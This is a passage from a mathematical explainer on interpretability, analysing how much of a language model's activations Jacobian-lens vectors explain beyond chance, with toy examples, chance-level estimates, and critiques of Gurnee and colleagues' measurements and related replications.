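The squared lengths of $y$ and the remainder therefore add up to the squared length of $x$, even if the chosen tokens aren't the best ones. In the toy example, a better pair exists than the one OMP chooses. OMP's reconstruction is (4, 2.4, 1.2) and its remainder is (0, 0.6, −1.2). Their squared lengths are 23.2 and 1.8, which add up to 25, the squared length of $x$.

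The rule does not hold when the weights are unfinished. In the example, matching pursuit's reconstruction has a squared length of 28.1, or 112% of the original's, while the remainder has 10%. The reconstruction is too long because matching pursuit did not lower the weight on "spider" after adding "web". Measuring the explained share by the reconstruction's squared length would give an impossible 112%, whereas the usual formula, based on the remainder, gives 90.3%.

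The share explained by gradient pursuit, measured from the remainder, is a lower bound on what $k$ lens vectors can explain. Every sum the search considers is a point in the J-space, so the share can't exceed what the best $k$ tokens would achieve. Choosing worse tokens or stopping before the weights are fully optimized can only lower it.

The remainder can still contain directions that the lens would decode as words. In the example, OMP's remainder has an inner product of 0.6 with "legs". Gurnee and colleagues call one of their remainders "J-orthogonal", but an exact fit only guarantees that the remainder is at right angles to the lens vectors with positive weights, and it may still align with others.

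### Negative weights

The formal appendix of Gurnee and colleagues is inconsistent about whether weights can be negative. It describes cones of nonnegative combinations, but its formula for the J-space uses the full span of each set of $k$ vectors, which includes sums with negative weights. It also defines the J-space component as the orthogonal projection onto that span. The appendix lists "positive coefficients only" as a possible refinement, although the main text already includes this restriction in the definition.

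The choice between the span and the cone makes little difference for some vectors. If we reconstruct the toy activation from "spider" and "legs", projection onto their span gives 4.8 times "spider" minus 0.2 times "legs" and explains 87.2%. The cone excludes negative weights, so "legs" drops out and the share explained falls to 87.1%.

The two definitions differ most for vectors like the reverse of the "spider" vector, (−2, −2, −1)/3. A span that contains "spider" explains 100% of this reversed vector. The cones explain 0%, because the reversed vector has a negative inner product with all four lens vectors, so its nearest point in the union of cones is zero. The span formula always gives a vector and its reverse the same share, so it cannot distinguish a concept from its opposite. Gurnee and colleagues specify nonnegative combinations in their experiments, so the cones are the right definition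 for interpreting their percentages.

Allowing negative weights can raise the explained share of a vector's squared length while making the description worse. When *thinkies v3* removed its restrictions on OMP, the cosine rose from 0.358 to 0.505, which roughly doubled that share. The search achieved this by giving enormous negative weights to rare tokens that the model had barely seen in training, and the documentation calls the result "semantically worthless". The restricted version also allowed only English words, so negative weights alone don't account for the whole difference.

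### More tokens, or a fixed subspace

Raising $k$ cannot lower the best possible share, since the extra token can have a weight of zero, but it can change the description completely. In the toy example, the best single token is "spider", while the best pair leaves it out. If OMP selects three tokens, it adds "legs" to "spider" and "web" and solves for the weights again. The new weights are 0, 4 and 3, so "spider", which had the largest weight at $k=2$, drops out of the sum.

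Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of $k$ "somewhat arbitrary". They usually stop at 25 lens vectors because, for a typical middle-layer activation, adding a 26th would improve the fit less than adding a random direction would.

An alternative is to choose one subspace in advance and project every activation onto it. This requires no search, and the projection is always unique. A natural candidate comes from the singular value decomposition of the J-lens matrix,

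$$J_\ell=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

in which the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions at layer $\ell$, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the later layers on average carry one to the other. (Here $v_i$ no longer stands for a lens vector.) The strongest few input directions span a subspace with the largest average effect on the final vector.

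*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains how this subspace relates to the J-space. If $w_q$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $q$, the token's lens vector is

$$j_q=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot w_q)\,v_i.$$

Every lens vector is a mixture of the same input directions, in proportions that depend on the token. The J-space contains only sums of a few lens vectors, so it isn't the subspace spanned by the strongest input directions.

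A 25-dimensional subspace uses the same 25 directions for every activation, whether it's about spiders or tax law, while the J-space uses 25 tokens chosen for each one. But the subspace allows any combination of its directions, including negative amounts and blends of hundreds of words, so even when it explains a large share of the activations, a short list of words might not explain as much.

The distinction matters more in some layers than in others. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens vectors vary mostly within a small subspace in the early layers. About a third of the way through the model, they spread out to cover most of the residual stream, so from that point on a small fixed subspace would miss much of what they can represent.

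### The same share with different words

Limiting the number of tokens doesn't guarantee a unique description. In the toy example, 4.35 times "spider" plus 0.35 times "spiders" equals (3.2, 3, 1.6). So does 3.73 times "spiders" plus 1.93 times "legs", because the three lens vectors lie in one plane. Both descriptions explain 87.2% of the activation, but only the second includes "legs".

Even when the best description is unique, a tiny change in the vector can replace it. Suppose $k=1$ and the only lens vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The best token for (1.01, 1) is "cat", and for (1, 1.01) it is "dog". The explained share is the same for both, at about 50%. In general, if $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the J-space, then

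$$|d(x)-d(x')|\le\|x-x'\|.$$

A small change to a vector changes the size of its remainder only slightly, but it can move the nearest point from one cone to another. So a stable percentage across repeated measurements is not evidence that the tokens are stable too.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a direction in the open model Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. Each direction is the model's average activation as an ordinary assistant minus its average activation while playing a role. They described each direction both by gradient pursuit and by ranking tokens on their inner products with it.

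The first token that gradient pursuit selected was fairly consistent across languages. It was "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. The exception was Chinese, where it was the fragment "mitig". The later selections were much harder to interpret. For English, they were a punctuation mark, a line break, "Activities" and a Chinese word meaning "generation" or "substitute". The plain ranking for English was easier to interpret: "recommendations", "Activities", "assistance", "additional" and "related".

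The order of selection probably explains this. The first token is chosen to match the whole direction, while each later one is chosen to match only what is left, and a fragment with no relevant meaning may do that best. Some of the variation between languages must also be real, because the directions themselves differ, with an average cosine of 0.743 with the English one. The first token is more reliable than the fifth, but the toy example shows that the best description can leave out even a clear first choice.

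### Comparing two J-spaces

Researchers may need to compare two J-spaces, for instance to find out how much changes when they compute the Jacobians differently or add vectors for phrases. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing how well the two spaces approximate the activations that a model actually produces. Comparing their word lists would be misleading, because different tokens can describe the same vector.

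Let $d_F(x)$ and $d_G(x)$ be the distances from an activation $x$ to the nearest points of spaces $F$ and $G$. The proposed distance between the spaces is

$$\Delta(F,G)=\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big(d_F(x)-d_G(x)\big)^2},$$

with the mean taken over a data set of activations. A one-sided version measures how far $F$ is from being contained in $G$:

$$D(F\to G)=\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big(\max(0,\;d_G(x)-d_F(x))\big)^2}.$$

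$D(F\to G)$ counts only the activations that $G$ approximates worse than $F$ does. Suppose $F$ has errors of 3 and 4 on two activations, and $G$ has errors of 3 and 2. Then $\Delta(F,G)$ is $\sqrt{(0+4)/2}$, or about 1.41. $D(F\to G)$ is zero because $G$ does at least as well on both activations, and $D(G\to F)$ is also about 1.41.

If we add vectors for phrases such as "prompt injection" and keep $k$ the same, the new space contains the old one. The one-sided distance from the old space to the new one is therefore zero, and no activation is farther from the new space than from the old. The one-sided distance from the new space to the old one measures how much the phrases improve the approximation.

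Two different spaces can have a distance of zero. If every activation in the data set points along (1, 1), a J-space with only the "cat" vector (1, 0) and one with only the "dog" vector (0, 1) have the same error on each activation, so the formula gives a distance of zero even though the spaces have no direction in common. More varied data would give a nonzero distance, so the result depends on which activations are chosen. The errors are also in the activations' own units, so a few very large activations could dominate this average too.

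## How much of an ordinary activation do these directions explain beyond chance?

In Claude's middle layers, about 25 lens vectors explain up to 10% more of an ordinary activation than random directions do. The total share the lens vectors explain depends on how much random directions explain, which can be several percent.

### What chance alone explains

A direction explains a share of an activation $x$ equal to the squared cosine between them. For a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, this share averages $1/d$, or about 0.02% when $d$ is 5,120. A subspace spanned by $m$ random directions explains $m/d$ on average, so 25 random directions fixed in advance explain about 0.5%.

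A greedy search explains far more because it can choose. The cosine between $x$ and a random direction roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The probability that it exceeds $t$ standard deviations is very roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $n$ random directions, about $n\,e^{-t^2/2}$ will therefore exceed $t$, and this number falls to one when $t^2 = 2\ln n$. The best of the $n$ directions explains about $2\ln n/d$ of the vector. If each of $k$ choices does equally well, together they explain

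$$\text{EV}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{2k\ln n}{d}.$$

The open model Qwen3-32B has a vocabulary size $n$ of about 150,000 and a width $d$ of about 5,120. With these values, the best of the 150,000 directions explains about 24 times as much of a random vector as a typical one. Sixteen chosen directions together explain about 7% of the vector, and 25 explain about 12%.

These estimates are somewhat too high. The expression $e^{-t^2/2}$ overstates how often a normal variable takes extreme values, and the standard correction replaces $2\ln n$ with $2\ln n - \ln(4\pi\ln n)$. This lowers the best direction's advantage from 24 times to 19. Later choices also tend to explain less than the first. The first explains less than half a percent of the vector, so removing its contribution barely changes the vector, and the next choice is usually close to the runner-up from the original ranking.

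| Method | 16 directions | 25 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, $k/d$ | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Greedy choice, $2k\ln n/d$ | 7% | 12% |
| Greedy choice, corrected formula | 6% | 9% |
| The $k$ best matches in one ranking | 5% | 7% |

The result of a real greedy search should fall between the last two rows, because the search adapts a little to each new remainder. All of these figures are rough calculations for random vectors, not measurements from a model. Anthropic has not published the width of its Claude models, which matters because doubling the width $d$ halves the share that chance explains, while doubling the vocabulary size $n$ raises it by only about 6%.

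Choosing directions separately for each input also raises the explained variance in real data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies vectors that summarize satellite images. Its control was an SAE with 1,024 random, untrained directions, which could learn only which 16 to use for each image location. On AlphaEarth, a data set of 64-dimensional vectors, this control explained 78% of the variance. Using the same 16 random directions for every location would explain about 25%, and the best 16 for that purpose, found by principal component analysis, explained 70%. An SAE with learned directions explained 97%, which is 19 percentage points more than the control.

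The formula gives only a rough estimate because lens vectors are not independent random directions. Many are near-duplicates, so the search has fewer distinct directions to choose from. The effect is modest because the formula depends on the logarithm of $n$. If 150,000 lens vectors offered only as much variety as 15,000 random ones, the estimate would fall by about a fifth.

A bigger difference arises if the vectors are concentrated in certain parts of the space. If the activations and the lens vectors both lie mostly within the same 500 dimensions, 500 replaces 5,120 in the formula, and the first choice explains about ten times as much by chance. If the activations lie mostly outside the dimensions that the lens vectors cover, the lens vectors explain less by chance than the formula predicts. Researchers therefore need to run a random control on the same activations.

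The control must also use the same number of directions as the method it checks, and choose them the same way. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, a LessWrong post, reports that 200 fixed directions taken from the Jacobian explain 6.1% of concept vectors in Llama-3.3-70B. The post treats this as a replication of the 6–7% that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude with 16 chosen lens vectors. But Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so 200 random fixed directions would explain 2.4%, while 16 random directions chosen from a set the size of its vocabulary would explain about 3–4%. Because the two results have different chance levels, their similarity is weak evidence that the models are alike.

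### How many lens vectors beat chance

Gurnee and colleagues compare lens vectors with random directions to decide how many lens vectors to count in an activation. At each token position and layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they reconstruct the activation from a growing number of lens vectors, and do the same with random directions. They define the activation's occupancy as the number $K$ at which one more lens vector improves the reconstruction by less than one more random direction does.

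Occupancy is near zero in roughly the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau of about 25 at the median token position, with considerable variation between contexts. The plateau covers the band of layers called the workspace, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

The paper describes the control only as a set of random directions "of the same size", which could mean as many random directions as the reconstruction uses or as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Only the second reading fits an occupancy of 25. A random direction picked without a search adds about $1/d$ to the explained share, while the hundredth-best match among 150,000 random directions still adds about ten times as much. If the control's directions were picked without a search, even a vocabulary of meaningless vectors would beat it well past 100 directions, and occupancy would be far above 25.

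Near-duplicates among the lens vectors could make occupancy too low, because once the search has used one, the others add little. The control doesn't have this problem because its random directions are independent. The 26th lens vector might explain less than a random direction because the remaining lens vectors are too similar to those already used, even if the activation still contains something that a word could describe.

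Occupancy also differs from the number of concepts, because several lens vectors can together describe one broad concept. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving the model lists of 80 words and reading the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, however long the list became. In a single layer, only one or two were present.

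Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the model had read only "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few words of a list from one category, the readout contained nearly all 80 words, including those the model had not read yet. The model was apparently representing the category, and the lens showed it as many individual members. An occupancy of 25 could therefore mean that the model is representing 25 separate ideas, or a single idea that the lens shows as 25 related words.

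### The 10% ceiling

Gurnee and colleagues measured the share of an activation that lens vectors explain beyond chance. At each layer, they used as many lens vectors as the layer's median occupancy, then subtracted the share that the random control explained. The difference was at most 10% in the five workspace layers they report.

The lens vectors must explain a larger share in total, but the paper doesn't report how much the control explained by itself. If Claude had the dimensions used in the table above, 25 random directions would explain 7–9%, and a difference of 10% would imply a total of 17–19%. In a model twice as wide, the total would be closer to 14%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the 10% ceiling for the J-space component without mentioning the control, which makes it sound like a total.

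Subtracting the control shows how much more of an activation lens vectors explain than random ones do, which can differ from the share of the activation that consists of lens vectors. Suppose 25 lens vectors make up 15% of an activation and the rest has nothing to do with words. A good search will recover about 15%. Random directions will explain about 8% of the same activation, so the reported excess will be only 7%. The subtraction removes more than lens vectors gained by chance, because all 25 random directions were chosen for chance matches, while the lens vectors chosen were actually present in the activation.

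The excess over chance can also overstate how much the lens vectors explain. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and lens vectors may tend to align with the high-variation directions. Any set of vectors with the same tendency would then explain more than directions drawn evenly from the whole space, even if its labels meant nothing. A stricter control would draw random vectors that vary in the same directions as the activations. Another would rotate the whole set of lens vectors at random, which preserves the angles between them but breaks their alignment with the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the first kind of control for SAE features and the second for attention heads, but for explained variance they specify only that the directions are random.

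These uncertainties could move the figure by several points in either direction, but even if the total were 19%, about four fifths of a typical activation's squared length would be unexplained by the best 25-word description.

### SAE features aligned with the lens

Gurnee and colleagues also asked how many of an SAE's learned directions line up with a few lens vectors. This analysis doesn't reconstruct activations, so it avoids the problem of choosing how many lens vectors to use.

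They apply the J-lens to each feature's direction, as if it were an activation, and get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A feature that corresponds to a word should give a few tokens very high scores and leave the rest in an unremarkable heap. They measure this with excess kurtosis,

$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big((s-\bar{s})^4\big)}{\big(\operatorname{mean}\,(s-\bar{s})^2\big)^2} - 3,$$

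where $s$ is a token's score and $\bar{s}$ is the mean score. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to outliers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, $\kappa$ is zero. If 999 tokens have normally distributed scores and one more token scores 15 standard deviations above them, $\kappa$ is about 33.

One feature with a $\kappa$ of 20.9 responds to numerical limits. Only about one feature in a thousand has a higher $\kappa$. Its top tokens include "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish fragment "lím", and it is active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model isn't about to write "limit". Features for the loop variable in a countdown loop (0.3), section headers in academic papers (0.3) and the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5) are at the low end, and their top tokens have no apparent connection to what the features respond to. Most features have low kurtosis,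 and those with the lowest values mostly track syntax and formatting.

High kurtosis alone doesn't show that a feature represents an idea the model is using, because a feature that only makes the model write "the" next would also have a few tokens with very high scores. The analysis therefore excludes what the paper calls motor features. A feature counts as a motor feature if the token that actually comes next is among the feature's 10 highest-scoring tokens on more than 10% of the occasions when the feature is most active.

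The comparison at layer 50 used a million features, with random vectors of matching covariance as the baseline. The share of features that pass a kurtosis threshold begins to rise about a third of the way through the model. With motor features excluded, this share peaks at about 15% of the dictionary.

This 15% is a share of the features, so it isn't comparable with the 10% ceiling on variance. Every feature counts equally in that share, although one that is active at every token contributes far more to the activations than one that is active once in a million tokens. When the aligned features are active, they are more strongly active than average, but they are active less often, at least in the second half of the workspace band. The SAE may also have merged or split the directions that the model really uses, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

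Lens vectors may miss some of the content that words could describe. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's MLP block responds to different directions. In the early workspace layers, the blocks responded more strongly to the 1% of these features with the highest kurtosis than to the lens vectors. They suggest that these features may lie closer to the directions the model uses, because each lens vector has to correspond to a single token. If so, the 10% ceiling limits what single-token directions can explain, not everything the model could put into words.

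### The share of a single concept direction

A single concept direction can explain from half a percent to more than a quarter of the variance, depending on the data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separates true statements from false ones. For each of nine kinds of statement, they recorded the activation at the final token, subtracted the mean and trained a linear classifier, whose weights give the truth direction.

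They then removed that direction from the activations and found the direction along which the rest varied most. At layer 25 of 32, the two explained the following shares of the variance:

| Statements | Truth direction | Largest remaining direction |
|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| A city is not in a country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two such facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
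| Counting among 2 cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Counting among 5 cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Two counts among 6 cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

For arithmetic and the harder counting tasks, truth accounts for about 1% of the variance or less, while a direction unrelated to the classifier accounts for roughly 30–40%. For simple facts, truth is one of the main ways the activations differ. For negated facts and pairs of facts, it explains more variance than the largest remaining direction.

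The design of the data contributes a lot to these high shares. In each set, half the statements are true, half are false, and all follow the same template. Across hundreds of sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", little varies except the names and whether the claim is correct. Ordinary text also varies in topic, style and grammar, among other things, so the same direction would probably explain a far smaller share there. The 17% share here doesn't conflict with the 10% ceiling for 25 lens vectors, because that ceiling comes from whole activations in varied text.

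A fixed random direction in this model's 4,096 dimensions would explain about 0.02% on average, so even the lowest share in the table is about 20 times that. But the classifier learned its direction from only a few hundred to about 1,400 examples, and with so few examples for thousands of dimensions, a fitted direction can pick up directions of high variance even if the labels are meaningless. Training the same classifier on shuffled labels would show how large this effect is. Poulis and colleagues do not report that control, so it is hard to know whether the 0.5% for the hardest arithmetic is meaningful.

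A direction can be informative even when it explains little of the variance. The truth direction for counting among five cities explains only 1.1% of the variance, but its scores rank a true statement above a false one 82% of the time. For equations with one operation, a direction that explains 1% separates correct from incorrect answers well.

### Do the early layers hold anything the lens could read?

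Occupancy is near zero in the early layers, which means lens vectors do no better than chance there. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the model or the lens, as they do for the noisy readouts in those layers. Early layers may still be computing basic facts about the text, or the J-lens may fail to read these layers because it relies on an average effect across all later layers.

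One of their experiments suggests that something in the model changes about a third of the way through. They replaced a country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' initial vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so a faulty lens can't explain the result.

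But the experiment shows only when the model settles on an interpretation, and the earlier layers may still contain something a word could describe. When the input was a single country instead of a blend, the country's name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers.

In the early layers, the lens vectors mostly occupy a small subspace, which suggests a problem with the lens. If that subspace had 50 of the 5,120 dimensions, the lens vectors could explain at most about 1% of a random vector, however many the search used, while the random control could draw on all 5,120. Occupancy could then be near zero simply because the lens vectors span so few dimensions. Averaging over passages may partly explain why they do. Where an early activation's effect on the output is positive in some passages and negative in others, the effects cancel, leaving only what all the passages have in common.

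A later variant, the R-lens, provides more direct evidence. Its developers suspected that errors build up as the Jacobian is computed backward through the network, which would affect the early layers most. The R-lens uses the same readout formula and doesn't change how the model runs, but it simplifies the derivatives. It treats the scaling factor in each normalization step and the nonlinear factor in the activation function as constants, and where an MLP multiplies two quantities, it divides the effect evenly between them.

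With these changes, readable words appear in much earlier layers. When a prompt asks for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the J-lens first shows it at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" as the top word at layer 4, and the J-lens never shows it. The R-lens found more of the expected intermediate concepts in every model tested except the smallest model in each of two architectures, and its advantage grew with model size.

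The R-lens also seems to find directions that the early layers use. The developers removed the directions for intermediate concepts from the first half of the layers and measured accuracy on 30 two-step questions. In all but two of the models, removing the R-lens directions lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. This is good evidence that the J-lens misses content in the early layers of these open models, although nobody has run the same test on Claude.

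The boundary between early and middle layers may also be less sharp than it looks in Claude. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports a partial replication on Qwen3.6-27B. The review accepts the paper's central claims but not all the details about the structure of the J-space. Similarities between lens vectors divide Claude's layers into three blocks, but the reviewer found four or five less distinct blocks in Qwen. R-lens vectors give only two or three blocks for Qwen, so the number depends partly on the lens.

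A lens can rank "Japan" first even if the vector for that word accounts for a tiny part of the activation's length, so better readouts don't necessarily mean that word vectors explain more of an early activation. Tests of the R-lens measured readouts and accuracy, but not occupancy or explained variance. Repeating the reconstruction with R-lens vectors and a matching random control would show whether the early layers' low share is also a fault of the J-lens.

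## Do prompted concepts and silent intermediates differ in how much is explained?

Lens vectors explain 6–7% of the vector for a concept named in the prompt, and roughly 10–15% of the vector for a concept the model works out silently. Gurnee and colleagues made the two measurements in different ways for different experiments, which could account for the whole gap, so the figures are only weak evidence that silent concepts are easier to describe in words.

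### The two measurements

In an experiment on what the model can report, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the vector for each prompted concept ("Tell me about {concept}") with 16 lens vectors. The median share explained, over concepts and workspace layers, was 6–7%.

The experiment on intermediates used two-step questions. To answer one, the model might first need to identify China, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. Because the prompts could not name the intermediate, Gurnee and colleagues collected prompts that imply the same one through different cues and ask different questions about it. One prompt might mention the Great Wall and ask for the currency, while another mentions giant pandas and asks for the capital. Averaging the activations should keep what the prompts have in common, which is China, and cancel much of the rest. They then subtracted the mean over all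 intermediates from each average and approximated the result with 25 lens vectors, which typically explained roughly 10–15% of it.

Those 25 lens vectors don't always include the one for the concept's own name, so some of the 10–15% comes from related words. In a follow-up test, Gurnee and colleagues held the model's coordinates along the selected lens vectors fixed, and they added the vector for the concept's name whenever the search had left it out.

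| | Prompted concept | Silent intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept's name in the prompt? | Yes | No |
| Prompts per concept | One | Several, number unspecified |
| Baseline | Mean over 100 other concepts | Mean over all intermediates |
| Token position | Just before the reply | Unspecified |
| Layers | Median over the workspace layers | Unspecified |
| Lens vectors | 16 | 25 |
| Random control subtracted | No | No |
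| Share explained | 6–7% (median) | Roughly 10–15% (typical) |

The paper doesn't report how much either share varies between concepts, so the published figures don't allow a statistical test of the difference.

### The same results as lengths and angles

Gurnee and colleagues report no norm ratios, but if each reconstruction has the best length, they are the square roots of the shares:

| | Prompted concept | Silent intermediate |
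|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | 0.24–0.26 | 0.32–0.39 |
| Angle to the original | 75–76° | 67–72° |
| Length of the remainder | 0.96–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The gap between prompted concepts and silent intermediates looks smaller when measured by length. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the intermediate's share is 1.9 times the prompted concept's, but its reconstruction, relative to the original vector, is only 1.4 times as long. For both kinds of concept, the remainder is nearly as long as the original vector.

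The angles are more reliable than the lengths, because gradient pursuit may stop before it finds the best weights. Suppose a reconstruction explains 6.5% of a vector. At the best length, its norm ratio and cosine would both be 0.255. If it were too long, with a norm ratio of 0.30, it would need a cosine of 0.258 to explain the same 6.5%. The norm ratio is almost a fifth higher in the second case, while the cosine is only about 1% higher.

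### What nine more lens vectors could add

The reconstructions of intermediates used nine more lens vectors, and using more vectors explains more of any activation, even random noise. The estimates below show how much a search among 150,000 random directions would explain by chance in models of three widths. They use the same approximations as the earlier estimates for ordinary activations.

| Width of the model | 16 directions | 25 directions | Added by the last nine |
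|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 5–6% | 7–9% | 2–3 points |
| 8,192 | 3–4% | 4–6% | about 2 points |
| 12,288 | 2–2.5% | 3–4% | 1–1.5 points |

The midpoints of the published ranges, 6.5% and 12.5%, are 6 percentage points apart. The nine extra directions would account for 1 to 3 of those points by chance, depending on the unpublished width of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Increasing the number of lens vectors from 16 to 25 could add more than random vectors would, but the gain is probably limited, because each new vector in a greedy search usually improves the fit less than the ones before it. If the nine extra vectors improved the fit as much as the first 16 did on average, the share explained for prompted concepts would rise from 6.5% to $6.5\% \times 25/16$, or about 10%. The increase could therefore bring prompted concepts up to the bottom of the range for intermediates, but probably not to 15%.

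The table also shows that chance could explain much of the 6–7%, depending on Claude's width. If Claude were 5,120 dimensions wide, 16 random directions would explain almost as much of a prompted concept's vector as 16 lens vectors do. At a width of 12,288, chance would account for about a third of the figure. The share alone therefore doesn't show how well the lens captures prompted concepts. The experiments in which the J-space component changed what the model reported are better evidence, because a sum of accidental matches should have no such effect.

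Subtracting the amount expected by chance from both figures would still leave a gap. At a width of 5,120, about 1 point would remain for prompted concepts and 4 or 5 for intermediates. At a width of 12,288, about 4 points would remain for prompted concepts and 9 for intermediates. These estimates are as rough as the earlier ones for ordinary activations.

### One prompt or many

The vector for a prompted concept comes from a single prompt, while the vector for a silent intermediate is an average over several. Averaging can raise the explained share even if the lens captures both kinds of concept equally well.

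Suppose the activation for a prompt, with the baseline subtracted, has two parts at right angles. One part represents the concept and is the same in every prompt. The other is specific to the prompt and varies independently from one to the next. Let $\nu$ be the squared length of the specific part divided by that of the concept part. Averaging over $N$ prompts divides the specific part's squared length by $N$. If the lens explains a share $p$ of the concept part and a share $q$ of the specific part, the share of the whole is roughly

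$$\frac{p + q\,\nu/N}{1+\nu/N}.$$

With $p = 12\%$, $q = 4\%$ and $\nu = 1$, a vector from one prompt has an explained share of 8%, and an average over ten prompts has 11.3%, even though the concept and the lens are the same. The formula is approximate because the same few lens vectors have to fit both parts, but it shows that averaging alone could produce half the published gap.

The size of the effect depends on how much of a "Tell me about {concept}" vector is specific to that prompt. The baseline removes what the wording contributes equally to every concept, but not the effects of the wording that vary by concept, such as whether the model is about to open its reply with a definition, a heading or a question.

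Repeating the measurement with different prompts would show how large this part is. Yoo and colleagues did something similar in Qwen3-32B for their assistant direction, which contrasts the model's ordinary answers with its answers while playing a role. Two independent computations of this direction had a cosine of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili.

If two estimates contain the same true vector plus independent errors of equal size, the fraction of each estimate's squared length due to error is one minus their cosine. The cosines above therefore imply that noise makes up about 3% of the English vector's squared length and 11% of the Swahili vector's, even though each vector averages over 50 questions and the role-playing side also averages over up to 30 roles. This much noise has little effect on an explained share. For example, 11% noise would lower a share of 12% to about 11%. A vector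 from a single prompt could contain far more noise.

### Baselines, layers and the choice of concepts

One difference between the two baselines is that the mean over all intermediates includes the intermediate being measured, but this does not change the explained share. With $M$ intermediates, subtracting this mean gives $1-1/M$ times the vector obtained by subtracting the mean of the others, so the direction is the same.

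The range of concepts in the baseline matters more. If most of the other intermediates are countries, subtracting their mean removes what countries have in common and leaves what is particular to China. With a baseline of 100 miscellaneous concepts, the vector for China also includes what countries have in common. That could raise or lower the share explained, depending on how well the lens captures this common part.

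A small baseline can lower the share for a different reason. Subtracting the baseline's mean subtracts a little of every concept in it, and a nonnegative sum of lens vectors mostly can't reproduce these negative components. If the concepts' vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, a baseline of $M$ other concepts makes these components $1/(M+1)$ of the result's squared length, or about 1% for 100 concepts and 9% for 10. If Gurnee and colleagues used only a few intermediates, this effect would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

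The choice of layers could also affect the comparison. The figure for prompted concepts is a median over all the workspace layers, so it could combine, say, 4% in the early workspace with 12% near the end. If the figure for intermediates came mostly from the layers where the lens works best, the comparison would favor intermediates.

The difference could also come from the choice of concepts. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine between the model's activations and the lens vector for a word in the prompt, using countries, months, animals and number words. Countries had the highest cosines and number words the lowest. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words may be poor matches for the directions it uses. In either case, a set of intermediates with many countries would probably have a higher explained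 share than a mixed set of prompted concepts. The paper illustrates the intermediate experiment with China and France, but one example doesn't show how common countries were among the intermediates.

### The replication on Llama

Viswanath reported 6.1% for Llama-3.3-70B in an experiment on prompted concepts, nearly matching the figure for Claude. The vectors were made in almost the same way as for Claude. Viswanath used 24 concepts, including elephants, cinnamon, symmetry, betrayal and justice, and took the activations from layer 53 of the model's 80.

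The match is weak evidence because Viswanath projected every concept onto the same 200 directions, the strongest in the averaged Jacobian. Lens vectors also include weaker directions, so a concept can be close to a few lens vectors and still lie mostly outside those 200 directions.

The 6.1% is still clearly above the 2.4% expected from a random subspace, which would vary by only about a quarter of a point, so the concept vectors do favor the strongest Jacobian directions. Viswanath also tried larger subspaces, and the comparison with chance becomes less impressive:

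| Jacobian directions | Share of the concept vectors | Random subspace of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| 2,000 | about 30% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 49% |

Going from 200 to 2,000 directions adds 24 points, but 1,800 random directions would add 22, so nearly all the benefit beyond chance comes from the first few hundred directions.

Viswanath also reports 50% at 1,076 directions and 90% at 4,450. These figures can't measure the same quantity as those in the table, where the strongest 2,000 directions explain only 30%. Those 2,000 include the strongest 1,076, so they would have to explain at least 50%. The higher figures may be how much of the Jacobian itself the directions account for.

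The Llama experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, in an open model, the vectors of prompted concepts lie mostly outside the directions with the strongest average effect on the output. Although the percentages match, replicating the figure for Claude would require running gradient pursuit with 16 of Llama's lens vectors and comparing the result with the 3–4% expected from random ones. The experiment also included no silent intermediates, so it can't show whether they differ from prompted concepts.

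Other work on open models doesn't answer this question. *thinkies v3* reports that 13% is explained, twice the share for Claude's prompted concepts, but it measured vectors after mapping them to a late layer. That mapping strengthens the directions that affect the output, and those are the directions the lens is designed to capture.

Yoo and colleagues used gradient pursuit to describe their assistant directions but don't report how much of those directions it explained. Neel Nanda's partial replication on Qwen3.6-27B, in the review that Anthropic commissioned, focuses on what the lens reads out and the effects of intervening on it, so it doesn't help much in comparing prompted concepts with silent intermediates.

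### Why silent concepts might be easier to describe

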